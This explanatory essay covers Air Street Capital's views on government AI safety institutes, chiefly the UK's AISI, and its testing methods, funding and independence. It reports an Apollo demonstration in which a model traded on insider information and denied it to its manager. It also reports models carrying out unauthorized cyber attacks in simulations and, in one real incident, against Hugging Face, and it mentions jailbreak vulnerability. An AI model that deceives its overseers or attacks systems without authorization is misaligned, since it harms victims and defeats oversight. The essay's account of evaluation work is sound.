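# Nathan Benaich and Air Street Press on government AI safety institutes, including the UK's AISI

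## Who is Air Street, and what do AI safety institutes do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to reduce the risks. The UK launched the first one in November 2023, and the United States, Canada and others set up their own. Supporters want governments to be able to check what AI companies say about their models. Critics doubt that the institutes look for the right dangers or are worth the money.

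Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has written about AI safety policy since 2023 with colleagues at his firm, Air Street Capital. He has attacked the politics that produced the UK institute but praised the institute itself. Its chair is his friend and former co-author.

### The investor and his interests

Benaich came to AI from biology. *Nathan Benaich*, a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, lists a Cambridge PhD in cancer biology. In *Air Street Capital announces $232M Fund III to back AI-first companies*, Benaich says he made his first investments in 2013 and founded Air Street in 2019. He also calls it the largest "solo GP" venture firm in Europe, meaning one partner makes all the investment decisions. Such a firm seems very unlikely to publish a policy position that its founder rejects.

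Benaich is best known for the State of AI Report, a free yearly review of AI research, industry, politics and safety first published in 2018. Each edition ends with predictions, which he grades a year later. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) graded the previous year's predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The firm publishes its essays, newsletters and policy writing on Air Street Press, which it started in early 2024 to bring its scattered blogs together. The launch note lists "campaigning for policy change" among the things the firm had done since its earliest days. The one clear policy win Benaich counts is that the UK government accepted several of his proposals on how universities spin out companies.

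Benaich has help with the policy work. In *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, Benaich (2023) thanked Alex Chalmers of Air Street Capital as one of three colleagues behind that year's edition. In the summer of 2024, Air Street Press reported that "Alex", almost certainly Chalmers, had attended a roundtable at 10 Downing Street on the plan for AI and growth that the government was preparing.

Air Street invests in the industry that the institutes test. Benaich's holdings include Synthesia, which sells AI video software, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models that many developers use. They also include Poolside, which he describes as a frontier AI lab with business and government customers. Frontier labs build the most capable models, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Benaich has also backed Delian Alliance Industries, which makes autonomous defence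 systems.

Rules that made releasing a model more expensive could cost some of these companies money. A government that spent more on defence technology or domestic AI could become their customer. Benaich's advice to governments can therefore coincide with the interests of his portfolio, though this doesn't show whether he is right about safety institutes. He does not hide the overlap, and in the 2026 report he names four of his own companies while arguing that robotics is close to a breakthrough.

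### The Hogarth connection

Ian Hogarth founded the start-up Songkick and the venture fund Plural, and he co-wrote the State of AI Report with Benaich from 2018 to 2022. Their last joint edition was friendly to safety research. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's count. They also called the growing recognition of safety academics a promising sign. In the same piece, Benaich introduced Hogarth as "my friend".

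In June 2023 the UK government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the UK institute. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* set out terms to manage his conflicts of interest, including his agreement to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. He also gave up his part in the report, and Benaich explained Hogarth's absence to readers that October. Hogarth still chairs the institute in 2026.

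Nitarshan Rajkumar also joined the government, pausing his PhD to do so in April 2023. Benaich and Hogarth had thanked him in the 2022 edition for his help on AI safety. When Hogarth arrived two months later, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in the department.

So Benaich probably understood the founders' reasons better than most outside critics. As a friend, he also had a motive to go easy on the institute while attacking the policy around it, and this may have influenced his later praise of the institute.

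### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce had a rather different job when the government announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for AI infrastructure and purchases by public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, meaning AI that the country could count on as its own, and wide adoption across the economy. The brief already included safety, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the UK could develop.

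By September the emphasis had moved to research and testing. Hogarth's team, now called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". In that first progress report, Hogarth wrote about recruiting researchers and partnering with outside testing groups, but did not mention public-service pilots. He argued that a state body was needed as a neutral tester, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

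Hogarth also expected the technology to move fast. A few days later, at a House of Lords inquiry, a peer asked him whether language models were overhyped or underhyped. He answered that they were underhyped, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said the computing power behind a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that people are bad at thinking in exponentials.

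Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November, at the close of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies, welcomed the institute and also looked to the government to act on talent, computing power and investment.

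The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the UK's AI Safety Institute, published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. The institute's mission was to make it less likely that a sudden leap in AI would catch Britain, or the rest of the world, off guard. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. DSIT gave this work to the state because most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results, and because some national security tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

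DSIT also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not decide what the rules should be, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. There was no special law for it to enforce. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Britain founded an institute to monitor the risks but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models.

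### How a test works

The institute's most distinctive work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the company releases it. AISI cannot test every model. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that it picks models by their likely risk, judged mainly from how much computing power went into training and how widely people will be able to use the model.

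AISI needs developers to give it access to their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* traces this access to voluntary commitments that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the Bletchley summit.

Once it has access, AISI tests in four areas:

- **Misuse:** whether the model would help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon.
- **Societal impacts:** what the model does to the people who use it, for instance through bias or manipulation.
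- **Autonomous systems:** whether the model can act by itself in ways that people would struggle to oversee.
- **Safeguards:** how easily a user can get round the protections that the developer has built in.

Two early examples give an idea of the range. In a test of bias, AISI's researchers asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead. In a demonstration built for the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research, a partner organisation, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and told it that insider trading is illegal. A simulated colleague then gave it an inside tip while the company was in trouble. The model traded on the tip 70%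 of the time, and frequently denied having had it when its simulated manager asked. AISI warned that one demonstration in a toy setting doesn't show how often this would happen in real use.

The tests themselves differ a lot in cost. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the staff described three tiers, which they called a work in progress:

1. Automated tests come first. The model answers large sets of questions, and a second AI system marks the answers against a scheme written by experts. The model may also get tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
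2. If the results suggest a jump in a worrying ability, people step in. They work by hand to draw out the model's best performance and look for new ways past its safeguards. This takes another week or two.
3. For the most serious findings, specialists spend several weeks probing the model. AISI may also run a trial to see whether people do a task better with the model than with an ordinary internet search.

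The first tier is the weak point of this design, because if a quick automated test misses an ability, nobody orders the slower tests that might have found it. AISI itself raised this possibility and called it an open scientific question. A model can also often do more than a tester discovers in a few days, since later users will try other prompts, add tools or train the model further.

AISI gives its findings to the developer as feedback, with no guarantee that they are accurate. It also uses its work to inform ministers and officials, and it publishes some results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that bears on national security. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. The developer decides how to respond to the findings, since AISI cannot order it to delay a release or fix a problem. Nor can AISI make a developer hand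 over a model for testing.

The first technical results that AISI published show what comes out at the end. They are history now, and they come from a baseline exercise on models that were already on the market, so they illustrate the tests but not the early access. In April 2024 the staff tested five large language models from major labs, and on 20 May AISI published the headline results. It did not name the models, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. A copy of the post, AISI (2024), has the main findings:

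- On more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology, models did about as well as people with PhD-level training.
- Several models solved simple cyber security challenges meant for high-school students, but struggled with challenges meant for university students.
- Two models completed short tasks as agents, such as simple software engineering problems. Neither could plan and carry out the longer sequences of steps that harder tasks needed.
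- All five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Because the results used colour names, readers could learn something about the state of the technology but not which company had the weakest safeguards. This limited the public pressure the results could put on any one lab.

By then AISI had tested at least one frontier model before release, as Hogarth confirmed in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), again without naming the model. The institute then had more than 30 technical researchers. It now has over 100, and £66 million a year, according to AISI. The models have changed even more. In April 2024, the tested models could not reliably finish a complex task. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies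 on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### The American institute and the network

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, under the Department of Commerce, at about the same time as the British one. The two signed an agreement in April 2024. Under the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, they planned to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a public model and explore staff exchanges. AISI also lists joint pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model, which went beyond that plan. Britain also made agreements with Singapore and Canada, and Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that he wanted a network of such institutes, partly to make it simpler for companies to deal with many governments. In 2025, AISI became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials, and the American institute became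 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

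## Did Air Street think governments were worrying about the wrong risks?

Air Street largely thought so. Between 2023 and early 2025, it argued that politicians had become fixated on speculative dangers from future AI, and that bad laws might follow. It objected most to the attention politicians gave existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. But in 2023 it supported the taskforce that became AISI, and it did not ask governments to stop testing models.

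### The 2023 summit essays

In March 2023 the UK government published a plan that left existing regulators in charge of AI. Over the next few months, prominent researchers signed letters warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the government announced a global summit on AI safety. Air Street Press worried that ministers would lose their nerve and drop the plan, so it published a long defence of it before the summit.

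The defence treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like the personal computer. On this view, its danger depends mostly on where people use it, so the regulators who know each setting are the best judges. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, would handle medical AI, and the Information Commissioner would handle privacy. If a new kind of problem appeared, Parliament could legislate for it, as it did with the Computer Misuse Act. Britain never passed a precautionary law on computing in general, and Air Street saw no reason to treat AI differently.

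The firm admitted that, as an investor in AI companies, it was "sceptical of the most pessimistic narratives". Even so, it approved of the £100 million taskforce and its safety remit. It suggested that the UK help build a model evaluation industry and make red-teaming (deliberately trying to get a system to misbehave) normal. It also praised Rishi Sunak for getting OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their models without passing a law. It accepted that the rules might have to tighten if AI became much more capable.

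The computer comparison works well for harms that happen one at a time and that a regulator can correct, but badly for a model that helps somebody release a pathogen, because the first case could be a disaster. The MHRA itself requires companies to get a licence before they can sell a medicine, rather than waiting for the first case of harm.

A second Air Street Press post, *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, argued that democracies had little to gain from inviting a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions, particularly when they had yet to agree among themselves. The firm thought the calls to include China showed how unserious the proposals for global AI governance were. Sunak invited China anyway. In a speech reported in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, he said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the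 leading AI powers.

China attended the UK's AI Safety Summit, and Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, treated this as an achievement but noted open questions about China's cooperation with the United States. Nearly three years later, President Xi Jinping was promoting a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which people see as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). This fits Air Street's low expectations, although Sunak had claimed only that talking was worth a try.

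### Two friends and the NHS

In September 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began hearing evidence on large language models, with a focus on the next three years. Hogarth appeared on 12 September and Benaich a week later. Both brought up the National Health Service but drew very different lessons from it.

The chair of the Communications and Digital Committee asked Benaich what was keeping investment out of the UK. He talked about university spin-outs, unstable politics and the shortage of skilled people, and then about official hostility to technology. "We seem to be obsessed with AGI potentially hacking the NHS," he said, adding that nobody needs AGI to hack it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) He said DeepMind had set out to transform the NHS with AI but ended up with a task management app for clinicians,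 which he blamed on the NHS's outdated infrastructure.

Hogarth had used the NHS as a warning when he reminded the Communications and Digital Committee of WannaCry, a ransomware attack that did about £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts. He said people at the leading labs had begun to point to new risks in cyber security and biology, and that acting late could do great harm. Baroness Harding asked if his taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. Hogarth said no, and called it "a sequencing challenge" in which the urgent dangers came first and the work on opportunities would build up in parallel.

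The 2017 WannaCry attack supports both Benaich's and Hogarth's arguments. It happened long before anyone had a capable language model, so Benaich was right that the NHS's security problem did not begin with AI. But if a simple attack could do that much damage, giving attackers better tools would be dangerous. Hogarth was also talking about models that help human hackers and bioterrorists, and those models don't have to be AGI. Benaich's joke was a fair criticism of the political mood in 2023, but it didn't apply to most of the taskforce's work.

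In *AI and the Future of Britain*, his prepared notes published by Air Street Press, Benaich warned against "AI exceptionalism" and wrote that "we don't normally heavily regulate things on the basis of hypothetical future risks". He didn't think any frontier model likely to become open source in the near future would be powerful enough to pose a serious safety risk. He also argued that no other industry holds the original developer liable for everything others do with a technology. But he expected developers to make sure a model was properly audited and tested before release. He and Hogarth therefore agreed that models should be tested first, though Hogarth added that the company should not be the only one testing them.

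### What the Lords committee concluded

The committee reported on 2 February 2024. The same day, Benaich added an update to his notes, telling readers that the peers wanted the government to "reject the safety panic + regulatory capture" and urgently upgrade the UK's capabilities. (Air Street Press was using "regulatory capture" for the bending of rules to suit the big companies.)

Much of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) supports that summary. The peers wrote that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They pointed to the taskforce's move from adoption to frontier risk during 2023, and to the government's decision that year to disband two advisory boards whose work included the benefits of AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who gave evidence, said that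 the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, conceded that the tone had shifted back and forth.

The committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. It thought it almost certain that no existential catastrophe would happen within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It wanted ministers to focus more on AI's opportunities and on the crimes AI was already making easier or cheaper, naming cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation.

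Air Street's one-line summary left out the rest of the committee's conclusions. The committee considered catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm short of extinction, separately from extinction risk. It set the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It judged such an event unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and it was troubled by the lack of agreed warning signs. McLean told the committee that identifying these was part of AISI's job. The committee asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how AI could lead to a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because it thought relying on a few companies' voluntary promises would be naïve.

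The peers agreed with Air Street about existential risk and the government's priorities, but they asked for more work from the safety institute and more compulsion than Air Street had supported. Someone who read only the update would not have guessed this.

### The case for acting early

Some peers thought the committee had been too relaxed about existential risk. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) is the transcript of their November debate on the committee's report. Lord Strasburger counted only seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259. The committee had written that it hoped such concerns would decline, but he was not willing to rely on hope. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who compares spending on potentially devastating risks to buying fire insurance. Lord Knight agreed that a catastrophe was not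 imminent but still wanted regulation, noting that medicine and defence have guard-rails against risks to humanity.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, told the House of Lords that fear must not dominate the conversation and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. She still supported mandatory tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models.

Much of this disagreement comes from the different periods each side had in mind. The committee limited its inquiry to three years, and its ranking of the risks is easy to defend over that period. Strasburger was thinking about the longer term. The insurance argument shows that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify spending money now, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and it assumes that the spending would reduce the risk.

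Other witnesses had made a more practical case for starting early, which is that governments are slow. Jean Innes, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the first IVF took place in 1978 but Parliament did not pass a law on fertility treatment until 1990. She did not believe that AI would allow nearly as much time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a long-standing advocate of AI safety, told the committee that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers could not do the same. He thought that adding safety after building a system "just does not work".

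Both points count against Air Street's preference for dealing with problems as they arise, but they are better arguments for early testing than for early legislation. A law written in 2023 might have been out of date by 2025, as Air Street warned, while a team that started building tests in 2023 would have had two years of practice by then.

### The January 2025 essay

Air Street made its fullest statement on the risks themselves in *Vibe shifts*, a January 2025 Air Street Press essay subtitled "is AI still an existential risk?" The firm had noticed that the argument over AI safety had cooled since 2023, and it gave several reasons. Some were political, such as Donald Trump's return to the White House. Others were about the evidence and come down to four claims.

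**Many alarming results came from contrived conditions.** Air Street had covered some eye-catching safety research in its 2024 report, but said many of the results needed highly convoluted attacks that would be hard to repeat in the real world. This is a fair criticism of a lot of the research, and AISI gave a similar warning about the insider trading demonstration at Bletchley. But a contrived test can still show that a model is able to do something, which is worth knowing before anyone finds an easier way to make the model do it.

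**Air Street thought misinformation was overhyped.** Pundits predict before every big election that deepfakes will wreck the information ecosystem, and Air Street observed that this had yet to happen. It said studies suggested that misinformation was a peripheral problem. The Lords committee, by contrast, had made disinformation one of its urgent priorities. Lyric Jain, who runs a firm that counters disinformation, had told the committee that material like Russia's for the 2016 US election, a campaign that cost at least $10 million, would now cost an estimated $1,000 or so to generate. But that figure covers only the cost of making propaganda, which may still persuade very few people. Air Street was probably right, at least about elections up to the end of 2024.

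The essay called AI biorisk, the danger that AI helps somebody make or release a biological weapon, "more hypothetical than real". It gave no new evidence for this and referred readers to the firm's earlier coverage.

**Agents were too brittle for sophisticated misuse.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. Air Street reminded readers of the panic over AutoGPT, an early agent program from 2023 that never lived up to the fears about it.

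Air Street was describing the technology as it stood. It also praised the UK's institute and warned in the same essay that people tend to underestimate technology's long-term effects. It would therefore be unfair to read the essay as a prediction that these dangers would never arrive. But Air Street used the claims to explain why the panic had faded, so it matters how long they stayed true.

### What has happened since

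AISI's first tests had already cast some doubt on the biological claim when Air Street published it. In those tests, models did about as well as PhD-trained people on written questions. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence with a language model as with only the internet.

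A workable plan is still far from a weapon, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had noted that an attacker would also need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. If "real" means an actual attack, the AISI result doesn't refute Air Street. But it does show that AI can take a beginner further than a search engine can, which is the kind of help the institute had set out to measure. By the end of 2025, "more hypothetical than real" was too dismissive of that evidence.

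The claim about agents was accurate, or nearly so, when Air Street made it. The models in AISI's first tests had failed at longer tasks, but later models improved quickly. According to the Trends Report, models in 2025 completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete tasks that would usually require a person with more than ten years of experience.

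In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Even so, "brittle" is the wrong word for a model that can complete this attack.

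AISI's later findings on GPT-6 Astra suggested the same thing. There was also a real incident, outside simulations, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chatham House ranked what the model had done as the most important news of that week.

Air Street's claim about agents therefore held for little more than a year. This counts against the view that governments could wait for a danger to become concrete before preparing for it, because AISI needed most of that time to hire people and build its tests. It gives much less support to the fears of extinction that Air Street was mainly attacking, because a model that breaks into a network is a serious security problem but still some way from one that humanity cannot control.

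Air Street's emphasis had shifted by October 2025. In that month's State of AI Report, Benaich wrote that the existential risk debate had cooled and given way to more concrete questions about reliability, cyber resilience and the governance of increasingly autonomous systems. Hogarth had put cyber attacks near the top of his list of risks when he spoke to the Lords in 2023.

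## Did Air Street think the institutes were worth their cost and independent of the labs?

Air Street thought the UK's AISI was very good. It also rejected a popular theory that big AI companies were spreading fears about safety to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. It said much less about whether AISI can be independent of companies whose goodwill it needs.

### What Air Street calls wasted money

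Air Street set out its standard for public spending on technology in *Real talk*, published in March 2024, the day after then-chancellor Jeremy Hunt's Budget speech. The post complained about government investment that is "simultaneously expensive and unimpactful", and gave as its example the decision to raise funding for the Alan Turing Institute to £100 million. It said that very few people took the Turing seriously unless it employed or funded them, and that it had "wholly failed" to prepare the government for generative AI. It added that officials would have got a better briefing from the State of AI Report, which is free.

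That is partly an advertisement, but it contains a sensible test. If the government pays for expertise, it should learn things it could not have learned for free. In the same post, Air Street also wanted someone to review the organisations that receive technology funding line by line, to see "if they're builders or merely lobbyists". Air Street does not appear to have argued, there or anywhere else, that AISI was poor value for money.

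AISI does fairly well on both counts. Before the UK set it up, only AI companies could do this kind of safety testing, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), so no free report could have replaced it. AISI also built an open-source tool for testing models, released in May 2024, which became popular with businesses and other governments.

Air Street also thought governments could be too reluctant to spend. In a 2023 essay, Air Street Press sided with Kate Bingham, who ran the UK's Vaccine Taskforce and had to write a 100-page business case for the Treasury on the costs and benefits of discovering a Covid vaccine. The essay called this "overbearing process and penny-pinching" and compared it to the Air Ministry's reluctance to fund the jet engine, which delayed Britain's work on it. The government modelled its AI taskforce on Bingham's unit, so it would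 have been inconsistent for Air Street to ask AISI for a similar business case.

In January 2025, Air Street Press wrote that the UK had faced "initial scepticism" but had built "a genuinely world-leading institution focused on AI safety". As evidence, it noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their most powerful models to the British or American institute before release. It also mentioned that the 2024 State of AI Report had the longest section on safety research of any edition, including work on national resilience. Air Street did not discuss what AISI cost or what its tests had changed.

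TIME was nearly as impressed with AISI that same month. AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch, and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it had yet to prove that its tests made AI systems safer, because it often kept the results private and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them. This matters by Air Street's standard, since an institute could be the best in the world and still be "unimpactful".

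There is now more evidence of AISI's impact. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This work is useful, but outsiders still can't check how many of the fixes held.

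### What AISI costs

The government's spending plan, DSIT (2025), gives AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The drop after the first year is a 9% cut in cash terms, and the plan describes the money as enough to maintain current operations. The £240 million over those four years is about 0.4% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the period.

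In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. If AISI spends all of it within the same four years, its total will rise by half to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year.

The staff has grown faster than the budget. Its technical team has roughly tripled since May 2024, to more than 100, and AISI also lists teams for policy, operations and strategy. (The Star put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so the two are probably counting differently.)

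The budget also leaves out AISI's priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, in a national research resource and a supercomputing programme. In *Real talk*, Air Street Press had questioned a government figure of £1.5 billion for future computing, probably much the same money. It complained that ministers had never itemised the figure and that most of the money would go into one facility in Edinburgh that entrepreneurs could not use. This is the closest Air Street's criticism of spending comes to AISI.

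These sums are small next to what the labs can afford. The Treasury's October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, to which OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies AISI tests, will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three years of AISI's originally planned budget of £60 million a year, and more than two years even at £90 million. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the gap in resources is still very large.

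Some critics think AISI is underfunded. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, estimated in 2024 that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year to run. It thought regulating AI might cost even more because of the skills and computing power needed, and suggested that fees or levies on the industry could pay for it.

### Is AI safety a ploy by the big companies?

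Air Street mostly disagreed with the argument that AI regulation was a case of regulatory capture, even though it invests in start-ups and strongly supports open-source AI. Many opponents of regulation made this argument in 2023 and 2024. They said large companies were using the panic about AI to bring in rules that those companies could afford to follow but start-ups and open-source developers could not.

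Its main evidence was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to safeguard against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi thought the bill was less demanding than this sounds, and would mostly have required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

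Air Street disliked the bill, but argued in January 2025 that the fight over it had undermined the capture theory. If big technology companies were using safety to crush their rivals, it reasoned, they should have supported a bill that "would undoubtedly have harmed their open source competitors". Instead they opposed it or lobbied hard to weaken it. *After Gov. Newsom’s Veto, Is an AI Law in California Still Possible?* (Jurkiewicz, 2024) likewise describes Big Tech as "solidly opposed".

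This is good evidence against the crude version of the theory, in which the companies invented the safety scare to get strict laws. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture more generally. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare above public welfare. By that definition, a company can also capture rules by weakening them, so lobbying to dilute a safety bill could count if the original bill was in the public interest. Air Street thought it wasn't, but that is a separate argument.

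The companies also had different interests. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, backed SB 1047. It is risky to infer a whole industry's motives from its majority position on one bill, though Musk's support alone doesn't prove a plot, particularly as he had worried about AI for years.

Air Street had been more careful in June 2024, while the bill was still pending. Air Street Press' *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster* conceded that regulatory capture "is real" and that big companies will attempt it whenever they can. Air Street thought one could reasonably see Big Tech's influence in the White House's 2023 order on AI. It also described how a large company might abuse SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one of those. A big company could deliberately train a huge model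 badly, and smaller competitors' models that matched its poor performance would then fall under the law.

The same post also argued that a rule can help a company relative to its rivals and still leave it worse off, which is a better argument than the one about who opposed the bill. Air Street's example was GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which may give large companies some advantage over small ones but has also cost the large ones billions in penalties. Air Street thought the large companies would have killed the law if they could. So even if a rule would give a company an edge, the company may not have wanted it.

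Some of Air Street's other objections were tactical, and they may be right, but they have no bearing on whether regulatory capture is happening. Air Street called capture a "loser argument" because the argument takes too long to explain and officials do not like hearing that their allies have duped them.

All this is in tension with Benaich's enthusiasm for the Lords report in February 2024, which he read as a rebuke to both safety panic and regulatory capture. Four months later, his firm told opponents of safety laws to stop talking about capture. The two positions are compatible if capture is a danger when governments write rules but a bad explanation of why people worry about AI. Benaich's one-line summary did not distinguish the danger from the explanation.

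SB 1047 is also weak evidence about AISI's independence, because AISI writes no rules that a company could influence. The concern with AISI is that it might be lenient with the labs in what it tests or publishes, because it can't do its job without them.

### Testing by invitation

TIME's account of how the UK got its access suggests that the labs had more bargaining power from the beginning. In 2023 Sunak secured their promise of "early or priority access", and a small team in Downing Street then had to find out what that meant. The team asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed much deeper study than typing in questions. The labs refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted they should never have asked.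 They decided it was far more important to keep good relations with the labs.

The tests would run on the companies' own computers, and some researchers worried that a company able to watch them might adjust its model to pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. Its testers use substitutes, such as asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

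This is a reasonable workaround, but it weakens part of the original case for a state tester. DSIT had justified the institute partly on the grounds that national security tests need secret knowledge. People with that knowledge can still choose good substitute questions and judge the answers, but under this arrangement they can't ask the model the real question.

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the voluntary system was already starting to fail. Citing press reports, it wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. Even when AISI got access, it usually could not examine the training data. A company could also change a model after the test and release a version AISI had not seen. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing new drugs by standards that the drug company alone had set. It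 wanted AISI to have legal power to demand models and training data, and to block a release.

The complaint about missing models was soon out of date, because by January 2025 AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their launches. The complaint about dependence still applied in July 2026, when the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with "world-class technical capacity" but found that it still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Air Street therefore agrees with one of AISI's main critics about the quality of AISI's staff and tests.

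AISI presents its closeness to the companies as a strength, saying that collaboration gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their decisions about safety. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* invited developers to help work out good safety practices and stated that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. This closeness involves a trade-off, since a company might show a partner unfinished work that it would hide from a regulator, while a regulator would get whatever the law required and probably little more.

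AISI is also close to the labs through its staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI would find it hard to test frontier models without hiring people like this, but they may also tend to see things as the labs do. People move from government to the labs too. In a case that did not involve AISI, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

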